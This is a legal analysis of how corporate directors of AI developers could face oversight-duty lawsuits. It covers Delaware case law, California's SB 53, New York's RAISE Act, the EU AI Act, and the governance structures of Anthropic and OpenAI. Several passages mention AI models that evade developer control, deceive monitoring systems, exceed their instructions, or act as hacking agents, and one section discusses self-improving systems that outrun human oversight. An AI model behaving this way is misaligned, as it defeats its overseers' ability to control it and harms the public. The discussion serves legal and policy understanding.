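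She allows a theoretical exception for waste, meaning a risk that no board could have believed would benefit the company. (The only claim against Citigroup's directors to survive was for waste, over the retiring chief executive's pay package.) A release that was almost certain to ruin the developer might qualify, but one with a one-in-fifty chance of disaster and an enormous expected profit probably would not, however many lives were at stake, because the test concerns benefit to the company and most of the people at risk would be outsiders.

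Some scholars want a wider duty. Roy Shapira, whom Arlen cites, has argued that it should cover business risks that could do disastrous long-run damage to a company's reputation. Arlen objects that Shapira does not address causation.

Under current case law, the argument that the oversight duty does not cover a danger that breaks no law is stronger wherever a board made an informed choice. Directors who deliberately avoided learning about a lethal danger would be at greater legal risk, since Chandler's and Glasscock's opinions do not rule out a claim against them. Even then, shareholders would struggle to prove that the directors' ignorance caused the company's losses.

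### Suing over what customers were told

Most of Arlen's article is about a way around this obstacle. Weak cybersecurity is usually lawful in the United States, but misleading customers about it is not. Federal wire fraud law, the Federal Trade Commission Act and state consumer-protection laws all prohibit it in some form, and other statutes prohibit false statements to government customers. Arlen argues that an oversight claim can succeed if four conditions hold:

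1. The company made unlawful and materially misleading statements to customers about its security.
2. Misleading them was a mission-critical legal risk, because customers who depended on the product being secure would leave if an attack exposed the deception.
3. The directors knowingly failed in their duty to oversee those statements.
4. The statements caused the losses that the shareholders want to recover.

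SolarWinds is Arlen's main example. From late 2017 until 2020, the company told customers on its website that it followed a federal cybersecurity framework and had strong password protections. In its own 2018 assessment, it allegedly scored zero on 25 security controls and one on 50 others. In 2019 it could show compliance with only 6% of the controls in a federal security programme. Arlen takes much of this from the SEC's separate case against the company. She infers that the board either never required managers to report the gap between the website and the audits, or knew about the gap and let it continue. Either way, she thinks the shareholders would probably have won if they had sued over the misleading statements instead of the weak security.

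That seems too confident. Arlen herself accepts that the existing record does not establish what the directors did. The Delaware Court of Chancery reasoned in the SolarWinds case that lacking controls for one kind of risk does not in itself show bad faith. A board with a working compliance system might never have thought to check the website. Zurn's dismissal of the second Boeing case, a year after Arlen's article, suggests that judges will still want evidence that the directors knew they were neglecting something.

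Arlen suggests that her argument could extend to misleading statements about products that might kill large numbers of consumers. AI developers make many public statements about safety, including test results for new models. Several also publish a safety framework, a policy on how the company tests for severe model risks and what it does when it finds them.

How well a safety statement fits the first condition depends on its wording. Internal test results could contradict a specific claim, such as that a model failed every attempt to break into a protected network, but a claim that the company "takes safety seriously" is too vague to be proved false. Promises in a safety framework are harder to classify. A developer that promises certain tests and later skips them has broken its promise but not necessarily deceived anyone, though it is misleading customers if it keeps telling them that it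 follows the framework.

The second condition is harder to meet, because it depends on who would be hurt. A business that lets an AI agent work inside its computer systems is in much the same position as an Orion customer. It would have good reason to leave if the developer lied about how often the agent exceeds its instructions. A lie about the risk of biological weapons could be far more dangerous to the public, but a law firm that uses the model to draft contracts might not change supplier over it. Arlen's theory works best when the likely victims are paying customers, and the people most at risk from a biological weapon generally are not. Sales to government could make a difference, because a company that deceives federal agencies risks exclusion from federal contracts.

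### One release, two versions

Suppose a developer's tests show that its new model can break into well-defended company networks without human help. The staff expect the safeguards to stop most misuse but not all of it. The board hears this, spends a morning discussing it and votes to release the model because a competitor is about to release a similar one. No statute forbids the release. A few months later, criminals use the model to shut down a hospital chain. Patients die, the developer's customers cancel their contracts and its share price halves.

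In the first version, the company has told the public nothing false. A shareholder who sues the directors will probably lose at the outset, because the board used its reporting system and the business judgment rule protects its decision. The directors' knowledge of the danger makes their decision look morally worse, but it helps them in court because the minutes prove that they considered the danger.

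In the second version, the only difference is that the company's website assures customers that the model cannot carry out cyberattacks. The directors have read both the website and the test results. The company is now probably breaking consumer-protection law, and the directors know it. The shareholder no longer has to argue that the oversight duty covers business risk or show that the risk was mission-critical, because under the principle in the Massey Energy case, directors who knowingly let a company break the law for profit are disloyal.

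The damages, however, would cover losses caused by the lie, so the shareholder could try to recover fines for the false statement, the cost of customers' lawsuits over it, and sales lost because customers felt deceived. Losses from the hospital attack would be harder to recover, because the directors could have corrected the website and continued selling the model. Arlen recognises a rare exception, where the hidden problem is so serious that directors could not in good faith merely admit it and would have had to fix it.

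She also expects a duty of honesty to improve security indirectly, since customers will avoid a product whose maker admits it is unsafe. That is plausible for software like Orion, but less so for a model that is good at breaking into networks, because an honest description of it might attract some buyers.

Real cases would probably be less clear-cut than either version. The directors might have seen the test results without knowing what the website said, or read the website without ever asking for the results. Arlen's argument matters most in those cases, because the shareholder would have to show that the board knowingly failed to arrange for anyone to compare the website with the test results.

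### What shareholders have sued over

Delaware judges had not applied any of this to AI by mid-2026. Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026) confirmed this on 14 May in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*. In *Operational AI Washing*, Coleman, King and Janvier (2026) still knew of no final decision on 9 June.

Coleman and colleagues nevertheless predict that the courts will apply their existing principles to AI "without modification", and they tell boards that the doctrine's application is not in question. This is reasonable advice for a bank that uses AI to decide who gets a loan, because lending is heavily regulated. It settles little for a developer whose model is dangerous but lawful, because applying existing principles would leave the law on business risk as it stood after the SolarWinds case.

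Shareholders have brought derivative suits over AI against the boards of Alphabet and Apple in federal court in California, and both suits rest on alleged breaches of law. Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* reports allegations that Alphabet's directors ignored warnings that the company was unlawfully training its models on creative works, images and voiceprints. The shareholder blames this for a "tidal wave of litigation" over copyright and biometric information. The suit also accuses Alphabet of misleading the public, which resembles Arlen's theory. Law360's *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement* reports a shareholder's allegation that Apple's directors and executives knowingly used copyrighted material to develop the company's AI services, which is closer to the Massey Energy theory.

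These suits mainly concern how the companies obtained their training data, and barely address what the resulting models might do. A shareholder can allege a breach of positive law by pointing to copyright or privacy law. A shareholder who complained that Alphabet's board had paid too little attention to a dangerous capability would have had to identify a breach of some other law.

Shareholders are also still suing over security. In an amended complaint filed on 7 August 2026 in federal court in Minnesota, investors in the health insurer UnitedHealth accuse its board of ignoring governance and oversight risks for years. *UnitedHealth Investor Suit Alleges Security, Governance Lapses* (Tozzi and Voreacos, 2026) reports that the complaint draws on former insiders' accounts of how UnitedHealth handled cybersecurity after it acquired a company that later suffered the largest US healthcare data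 breach on record. The investors also allege that UnitedHealth shut down an internal audit programme that had revealed problems in its billing of Medicare, the federal health insurance scheme for older people. UnitedHealth declined to comment.

Like Marriott, UnitedHealth bought a business that turned out to have very poor security. But federal law regulates the security of health data, unlike that of most other companies' systems. If the court treats the case as one about oversight, UnitedHealth's investors may be able to identify a breach of law, which SolarWinds' shareholders could not do.

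## Which AI laws make model risk a matter of legal compliance?

An oversight claim is far easier to bring when the company has broken a law, and until recently hardly any laws dealt specifically with model risk. California and the European Union now have laws that do, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. These laws bind the company rather than its directors. For a board, it matters whether such a law requires any information to reach the directors, and whether breaking it would give shareholders the breach of positive law that SolarWinds' shareholders lacked.

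### What California requires

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It covers any "frontier developer", meaning a person or company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on a "large frontier developer", meaning one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

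The statute deals with catastrophic risk, which is narrower than model risk. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of these things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
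- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Help with weapons is a dangerous capability, and evading control is usually an alignment failure. An unsupervised cyberattack could involve either. Risks from information that is already publicly accessible in similar form do not count. A fall in share value does not count as property damage, although shareholders are most likely to sue over that loss.

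A large developer must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", the statute's name for a safety framework. The framework has to describe how the company:

- sets and tests thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and what mitigations it applies;
- reviews both before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house;
- uses outside assessors;
- protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model);
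- responds to incidents;
- manages the risks of internal use, including models that get round oversight.

It must also describe the "internal governance practices" that make sure all this happens. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

With each new model, a large developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models.

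All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If they discover that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The term covers theft of or tampering with model weights that results in death or injury, harm from a realized catastrophic risk, and loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. A model that breaks into another company's network without hurting anyone may not meet any of these definitions, which is relevant to the incidents of 2026.

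SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their framework. A statement is exempt if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances.

Only California's Attorney General can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation and apply only to large developers. A smaller developer that misleads the public still breaks the law, but this part of the statute provides no fine for it.

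### The clause that mentions directors

SB 53 requires almost no information to reach the board, except under its whistleblower rules. These rules protect employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not prevent such an employee from reporting, or punish them for reporting, a violation of the statute or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company, provided the employee has reasonable cause to believe the report is correct.

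A large developer must also give these employees an internal channel for anonymous reports. At least once a quarter, it must share their disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors, leaving out any director whom an employee has accused of wrongdoing.

This clause could matter a good deal in a lawsuit because it should give directors a researcher's warning itself rather than a managers' summary. They could hardly claim afterwards that nobody had told them, and a specific allegation of danger to the public looks much more like a red flag than the reports of late parts and inexperienced workers in the second Boeing case. But directors would also receive the company's response, and those who relied on it in good faith would have a decent defence.

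The clause only works if somebody complains. SB 53 does not require managers to show the board test results, incident reports or the summaries they send to the state. The $1 million penalty does not apply to the clause, because it is part of California's Labor Code. A court may, however, award legal fees to a plaintiff who sues successfully over that section.

A company can give its directors a larger role through its own framework. If the framework says that a board committee will review every risk assessment before a release, skipping that review would breach California law.

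### When a breach would support an oversight claim

Only the Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53, but that should not prevent a shareholder from bringing a derivative suit over a violation. The suit would enforce the directors' duty of loyalty, and under its own terms SB 53 does not limit rights or remedies under existing law. SB 53 is also positive law, so a company that violates it breaks the law regardless of who can impose the fine.

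The words "comply with" in SB 53 probably matter most. Suppose a large developer promises in its framework to test for biological-weapons capability before every release, then skips the test to keep up with a competitor. Skipping it would have been only a broken promise before SB 53, but is now a breach of law. Directors who knew and let it happen would be in much the same position as the directors in the Massey Energy case. Directors who had never arranged to hear whether the company was following its framework could face a claim under the first part of the oversight test, as Blue Bell's directors did.

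The shareholder would still have to show that compliance was mission-critical. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company in the "large" class, so defendants would presumably argue that it is trivial. But Blue Bell's main losses came from recalling its products and shutting its plants, and a court could likewise consider the harm the law is meant to prevent as well as the size of the fine.

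Connecting the breach to the company's losses would be harder. A late incident report causes a fine and some embarrassment, but releasing a model that the framework prohibited is much more closely connected to whatever the model then does. Even so, directors could argue that the board would have changed the framework, as SB 53 allows, and released the model anyway. That defence is untested, but it looks weaker than the one available where no law applies, because the company would have had to justify the change in public.

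### Frameworks that promise little

A developer writes the framework that it must obey. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis of an earlier draft that the bill did "not prescribe any particular standards" for developers' plans, and the enacted text has the same weakness. The framework must include capability thresholds, but the developer can apparently set them very high.

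Two developers might have equally dangerous models. One has promised not to release such a model until outside testers confirm that its safeguards work, while the other has promised only that senior managers will "take test results into account". Both release after a quick internal discussion. The first developer has broken the law, which gives its shareholders part of the basis for an oversight claim. Because the second has complied, its shareholders would have to rely on the unsettled law on business risk. A careful lawyer might well advise both companies to promise less in future.

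This has some limits. The framework is public, so a weak one may embarrass the company, and the law bars the company from describing weak safeguards as strong. But the law does not require outside checks. Legislators dropped a provision that would have required independent audits starting in 2030, according to a later analysis by the same Assembly committee. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by an advocacy group, concludes that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the Attorney General's suspicions.

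SB 53 does not itself prohibit releasing a dangerous model. A board fully informed of a catastrophic risk could still approve the release under it, provided that the company followed its framework, published honest summaries and met its reporting deadlines.

### New York's version

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) began as a rather different law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. They bring it close to SB 53, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The definitions of catastrophic risk, critical safety incident and large frontier developer are essentially the same, and so are the duties to follow a published framework and not to mislead. The main differences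 are these:

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after determining that it happened, or after learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it did |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
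| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None |
| What directors must receive | Employees' disclosures, every quarter | Nothing |

New York's wording on incidents is a little stricter about knowledge, because once a developer's staff have learned facts that clearly point to an incident, the company can't gain time by putting off a formal conclusion. But neither state's deadline runs from when the company ought to have known. If a model deceived its monitoring system and nobody read the logs, the deadline would probably not start running in either state.

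Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with New York's Department of Financial Services, naming the company's main owners and three contacts. The text published by the New York State Senate places no duty on directors. The department will have power to make rules, which might conceivably require reports to boards.

A breach of the RAISE Act would be about as useful to a shareholder suing directors as a breach of SB 53. The act gives private parties no right to sue over violations, but it leaves existing remedies in place. The law firm Davis Polk says the act does not provide for enforcement against frontier developers over false statements about catastrophic risk. That seems right only for developers below the revenue threshold, because the penalty clause covers any prohibited statement by a large developer.

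### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act goes further than either state law in requiring a company to find things out. Its strictest rules on general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced ones, and the act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four duties for their developers under Article 55(1):

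1. evaluate the model to identify and mitigate systemic risks;
2. assess and mitigate possible systemic risks;
3. track and report serious incidents;
4. keep the model secure, both physically and against cyberattack.

A developer that never tested its model could not comply. Under SB 53, the duty to test depends much more on the company's own framework.

These duties began to apply in August 2025. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce them by demanding information, model access or recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The duties fall on the company, and none of the four mentions directors.

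The code of practice does mention them. It is voluntary, and developers can follow it to show that they comply with the act. The European Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, and xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. Euronews (2025) reported that Meta refused to sign because it thought the code went well beyond the act. Meta must still obey the act and show its compliance in some other way.

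The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a reproduction of the text, sets out how a signatory should divide responsibility for systemic risk. The code presumes that a company has done this properly if, among other things:

- a committee of the "management body in its supervisory function", meaning the directors who supervise the managers, oversees how the company handles systemic risk;
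- an executive who does not run research or product development monitors that work;
- somebody such as the head of internal audit gives the supervising directors assurance that the process is adequate.

Management bodies must also oversee whether the people responsible for risk have enough staff, money, computing power and access to information.

This is the closest any of these texts comes to requiring the board to know about model risk. But "another suitable independent body", such as a council, can take the place of the supervising directors in the oversight role. A signatory could in principle send all its assurance reports to an expert council and leave its directors knowing little more than the size of the safety budget.

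Signatories to the code also commit to develop, release or use a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. They write their own criteria for this, as in California, but have to include a safety margin and justify the result to the EU's AI Office. The reporting deadlines are shorter than California's. After becoming aware of its model's involvement, a signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. It must report even if it only has a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm.

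Breaching Article 55 of the EU AI Act is illegal, but a company can depart from the code of practice without breaking the law if it complies with the act by other means. A Delaware court would also have to accept a violation of European law as the basis for an oversight claim. That seems likely enough, since an order to recall a model would hurt the company wherever the order came from, but the leading oversight cases all concerned US rules.

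### Self-improving AI and "The Ungovernable Machine"

The most direct attempt to connect SB 53 to the oversight duty is a Stanford Law School blog post, *The Ungovernable Machine*. It concerns recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system changes the code or training methods that determine its successors' capabilities. The post uses the term for systems whose changes last, whose ability to improve themselves compounds, and that have little human supervision.

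The post argues that such a system becomes impossible to oversee because of its makers' choices, such as switching off permanent logs to save money or letting the model put its own code changes into use without human approval. It calls these choices economically rational and therefore deliberate, which makes bad faith easier to argue. Because of the doubt over business risk, the post advises a company's general counsel to present the safety of self-improving AI to the board as a matter of compliance. SB 53 makes that possible because it requires the company's framework to address models that get round oversight and requires the company to report on internal use. The post concludes that SB 53 and the oversight duty both govern the boards of the leading developers.

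The post is right that a large developer has legal obligations about internal use of its models, and that its directors need some way of learning whether the company meets them. It also acknowledges that no court has treated self-improving AI as mission-critical, and that a breach of SB 53 would be only "one factor" in an oversight claim.

Several of the steps are weaker. The engineers who switch off the logs act deliberately, but an oversight claim depends on what the directors knew. If the directors knew and decided after discussion that full logging cost too much, that is the kind of business decision courts protect, unless a law required the logs. SB 53 does not require them. It requires a framework that describes how the company handles models that evade oversight, and a company could describe a very relaxed approach and then follow it. The reports on internal use cover "any assessment"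 of catastrophic risk, so they might omit an experiment that the framework did not require anyone to assess.

Calling a model risk a compliance matter, even in a memo from the general counsel, can't create a breach of positive law. But such a memo can show that directors knew about an existing legal duty, which would help a shareholder if the company later broke that duty.

According to the post, a board also has a bad-faith problem if it ignores its lawyers' advice about SB 53, but not if its lawyers never told it about the law. That is too lenient on the uninformed board, since the claim against Blue Bell's directors was not dismissed even though they had heard nothing. The post also omits the quarterly whistleblower clause, which would support its argument more than anything else in SB 53.

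The post also makes some smaller mistakes. It says penalties would come from the Office of Emergency Services, which only receives the reports. It suggests that a mid-sized logistics company with a self-rewriting routing program might be a "cleaner test case" than an AI laboratory. But SB 53 would not apply to that company, as the post notes for companies below the computing threshold, so a shareholder there might be able to complain only about business risk.

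### Pre-emption and the federal bills

Congress can override, or "pre-empt", state laws, and SB 53 expressly gives way to any federal law that does so. In an executive order signed on 11 December 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The privacy group EPIC has contested each federal move since then. It argues that no president or agency can erase a state's AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

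Congress had not made model risk a matter of legal compliance by early December 2026. In June, a House draft proposed overriding state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July, two of its backers, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, helped introduce the FRONTIER Act, a bill to set uniform national standards for independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

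Opinion in Congress then shifted. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. None would override stronger state laws. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that would evaluate advanced models and could block dangerous ones. Smith (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive November's midterm elections, though a federal standard could follow.

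The bills would affect directors mainly by changing what their companies know. Evaluations under any of the bills would produce findings that managers could not easily keep to themselves, because the government would also have them. The SAFE AI Act would go furthest by placing government evaluators inside the companies. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards, so a shareholder would have fewer breaches to cite.

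The MONITOR Act would affect oversight claims the most, because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. If a company released one without approval, a shareholder could point to a clear breach of federal law that was closely tied to any harm the model did. The company could not have avoided that breach by rewriting its own framework.

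## Does the company's legal form or home state change the answer?

A company's legal home is the state where it is incorporated, wherever its offices are. SpaceX is a Texas corporation. Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are both Delaware public benefit corporations, so their directors have to consider people other than shareholders. Both are based in San Francisco, but Delaware law governs their directors' duties, as it does for many companies with headquarters in California, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026).

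### What the public benefit statute requires

A public benefit corporation must name at least one specific public benefit in its charter. Section 365(a) of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires the board to manage the company by balancing the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named benefit. The rest of Delaware corporate law still applies, so Anthropic's directors owe the same oversight duty as Boeing's.

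The difference is clearest when safety costs money. Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation may consider outsiders' interests only as a means to long-term shareholder value. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Twitter. Elon Musk's offer was so high that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation have more freedom. They could refuse to release a profitable model because it endangered outsiders, without having to argue that refusing would eventually benefit shareholders.

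They have almost as much freedom to decide the other way. Under section 365(b), a balancing decision satisfies a director's duties if the director is informed and has no conflicting interest, and if someone of "ordinary, sound judgment" could have approved it. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) calls this in effect a statutory business judgment rule.

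The Delaware Court of Chancery decided *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management* on 29 July 2026. MPower Financing, a student lender and public benefit corporation, was running short of cash. A committee of independent directors accepted a rescue by two existing lenders that would raise their combined stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Shareholders sued, arguing that the directors should have pursued the highest value for shareholders, as an ordinary company's board must when it sells control. The court held that public benefit directors have no such duty and dismissed the case under section 365(b). The shareholders had not challenged how the committee weighed anyone else's interests, so the court did not have to decide how much a board must know about those interests.

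Damages are unlikely even when directors fail the balancing test. Under section 365(c), a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty under the charter clause that protects directors from damages, unless the director has a conflict of interest or the charter says otherwise. Owning the company's shares does not by itself create a conflict. A director whose wealth depends on the share price can therefore vote on whether to delay a model and still have this protection.

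The statute also limits who can sue. Members of the public cannot, because directors owe them no duty based on their interest in the public benefit or on the harm the company does to them. Under section 367, shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing requirement only if they together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, at a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. For a company worth $500 billion, listing would reduce the required holding from $10 billion to $2 million. Read literally, the threshold covers only suits over balancing, so an ordinary oversight claim against the same directors would not have to meet it.

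### Does balancing require finding out?

Directors can hardly balance the public's interests against others if they don't know how a model may harm people, which is the simplest argument that section 365 implies a duty to find out. The text gives this argument some support. The balancing requirement applies to how the board manages the company generally, not only to decisions put to a vote, and section 365(b) protects only informed decisions. Greco and Guarnera accordingly advise directors considering a sale or similar transaction to take reasonable steps to inform themselves about each of the three interests, and to record this in the minutes.

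Section 366 also requires the company to send shareholders a statement, at least every two years, on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The statement must give the board's objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, and objective facts about the results. An AI developer would struggle to write an honest statement if its directors knew nothing about dangerous capabilities.

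On a narrower reading, the statute requires directors to weigh certain interests but lets them decide what to find out. Being informed is a condition for protection under section 365(b), but a director who does not meet it has not automatically breached a duty. The board also sets its own objectives and standards for the statement due every two years, so it could measure success by medical discoveries and free access for schools, and barely mention weapons. The statement need not be public unless the charter or bylaws require it.

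The broader reading seems better, because a board that knows nothing about a major danger to the public is not balancing interests in any ordinary sense. Shareholders would still gain little by suing. A court might order the directors to do the balancing properly, but section 365(c) makes damages very unlikely.

A shareholder might try to get around this by combining the two bodies of law. The argument would be that section 365(a) is a statute, so a board that knowingly ignores harm to the public is breaking positive law, not just taking a business risk. This argument is untested, and section 365(c) probably defeats it. An oversight claim has to show disloyalty, and under section 365(c) a failure to balance the interests listed in section 365(a) is not disloyal for the purpose of damages.

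A charter that names the responsible development of AI as the company's public benefit could help the shareholder modestly, because directors would then find it awkward to deny that model safety is mission-critical.

### Anthropic's trust and founders

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* concedes that public benefit status allows directors to weigh the public's interests but does not make them directly accountable to anyone except shareholders. Anthropic therefore gave an outside body power over the board. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), by the lawyers who helped design the trust, describes this body as a group of experts in AI and ethics who would gradually gain the power to elect most of the directors.

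The share sale in November 2026 put this trust alongside a second centre of power. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for the sale, sets out five classes of share:

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | General matters, with one vote per share |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |
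| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing the directors who make up a majority of the board |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General matters, including the election of the other directors, with 50.1% of the votes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |

Only Class A shares were for sale (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Public investors could not elect a director against the founders' wishes, even if they all voted together. They can still sue, and $2 million of shares is a small holding for an investment fund.

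If the directors the trust elected showed no interest in model risk, the trustees could replace them without suing, proving bad faith or waiting for the company to suffer a loss. The prospectus describes the trustees as financially disinterested, so a fall in the share price should not deter them.

It is less clear how freely they could use this power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He expects the trust to take charge only once enough founders have left, and thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety. The trust was also slow to fill its seats. In early October, it was entitled to elect four of the seven directors, but one of those seats was vacant, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The agreement governing the trust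 was not public at that point.

The trust's nominees owe the company the same duties as the founders' nominees and must balance the same three interests. The trust can choose people who are more likely to ask about model risk, but the law does not require more of them than of other directors.

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Ortutay that the real test will come when pursuing the public benefit becomes costly. If the board chose profit after an informed discussion, a shareholder who sued would probably lose under section 365(b). No public official has a special agreement with Anthropic to enforce.

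### OpenAI's foundation and the attorneys general

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, which controls the for-profit company. The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed OpenAI's restructuring plan because they supervise charities. Both agreed in October 2025 not to object, on terms that hold OpenAI's directors to a stricter rule on safety than Delaware's statute does.

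The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the charter of OpenAI's for-profit company to make its board consider only the mission in safety and security matters, not shareholders' financial interests or any other interest. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people across most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. If tests showed that a new model could break into hospital networks, and fixing the problem would delay its release by three months, Anthropic's directors could weigh the lost revenue against the danger, but OpenAI's directors could not consider it.

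This could make OpenAI's directors easier to sue, though no court has considered the point. Section 365(b) gives directors leeway in decisions that involve balancing, but it arguably doesn't cover decisions in which the charter forbids balancing. A director who knowingly let a launch date determine a safety decision would also be defying the charter, which looks much more like bad faith than a poor judgment about priorities does.

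The mission-only rule governs how directors decide a safety question, but does not ensure that the question reaches them. Other terms come closer to a duty to know. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees how the whole group develops and releases models, and has an "effective approval right" over the for-profit company's actions on safety. The committee can halt a release even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. It can't sensibly approve a model it knows nothing about, so this power implies that somebody must brief it.

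The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the for-profit company's board, but he may attend all its meetings and must receive everything its directors regularly receive, plus any other safety information they are given. If managers don't tell the board about a test result, this clause doesn't require them to tell Kolter either.

Outsiders also cannot tell how far the approval right extends. According to the September 2026 update by the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), the right rests on a contract that OpenAI has not published, and the company has not said what it counts as a "safety and security" matter. The group reports Kolter's court testimony that the committee had twice formally requested a model delay and had caused other delays by asking for more information.

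More parties can enforce OpenAI's arrangement than Anthropic's, but the first of them, the foundation, is badly placed to do it. The foundation appoints the for-profit company's directors and can remove them, but the two boards have almost the same members. According to the critical review *OpenAI Report Card*, nine of the foundation's 11 directors, all except Kolter and Paul Christiano, also sat on the company's board by October 2026. Those nine would have to discipline themselves. The California agreement requires directors who serve on both boards to take annual training on their duties, which is a rather weak remedy for this conflict.

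The attorneys general are independent of the company. California can take disputes under its agreement with OpenAI to San Francisco Superior Court. OpenAI must give the state timely information about its operations, and 21 days' notice before the foundation consents to certain changes, such as a new mission for the for-profit company. Delaware's attorney general legally represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, identified as "all of humanity" in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). An ordinary public benefit corporation has no one who legally represents its beneficiaries in this way.

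California has sued OpenAI over safety. The suit, announced on 16 November 2026, names both the foundation and the for-profit company. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the complaint also alleges the company answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. If that is true, a right to timely information has not been enough to keep the state informed.

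Shareholders have the hardest route. While OpenAI remains private, they need 2% of its shares to enforce the balancing requirement.

### Delaware and Texas

Delaware weakened shareholders' position in March 2025 with Senate Bill 21, which narrowed their right to demand books and records and created a safe harbour for transactions in which insiders have a conflict of interest. Greco and Guarnera explain that the safe harbour generally protects a deal if disinterested directors approve it in good faith and without gross negligence, or if disinterested shareholders approve it.

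Shareholders challenged the safe harbour as unconstitutional, partly because it applied to past transactions, but the Delaware Supreme Court upheld it in early 2026 in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group*. The safe harbour covers approved transactions, so it does not protect a board that never asked about its models. The limits on inspecting records matter far more for model risk, but the case did not concern them.

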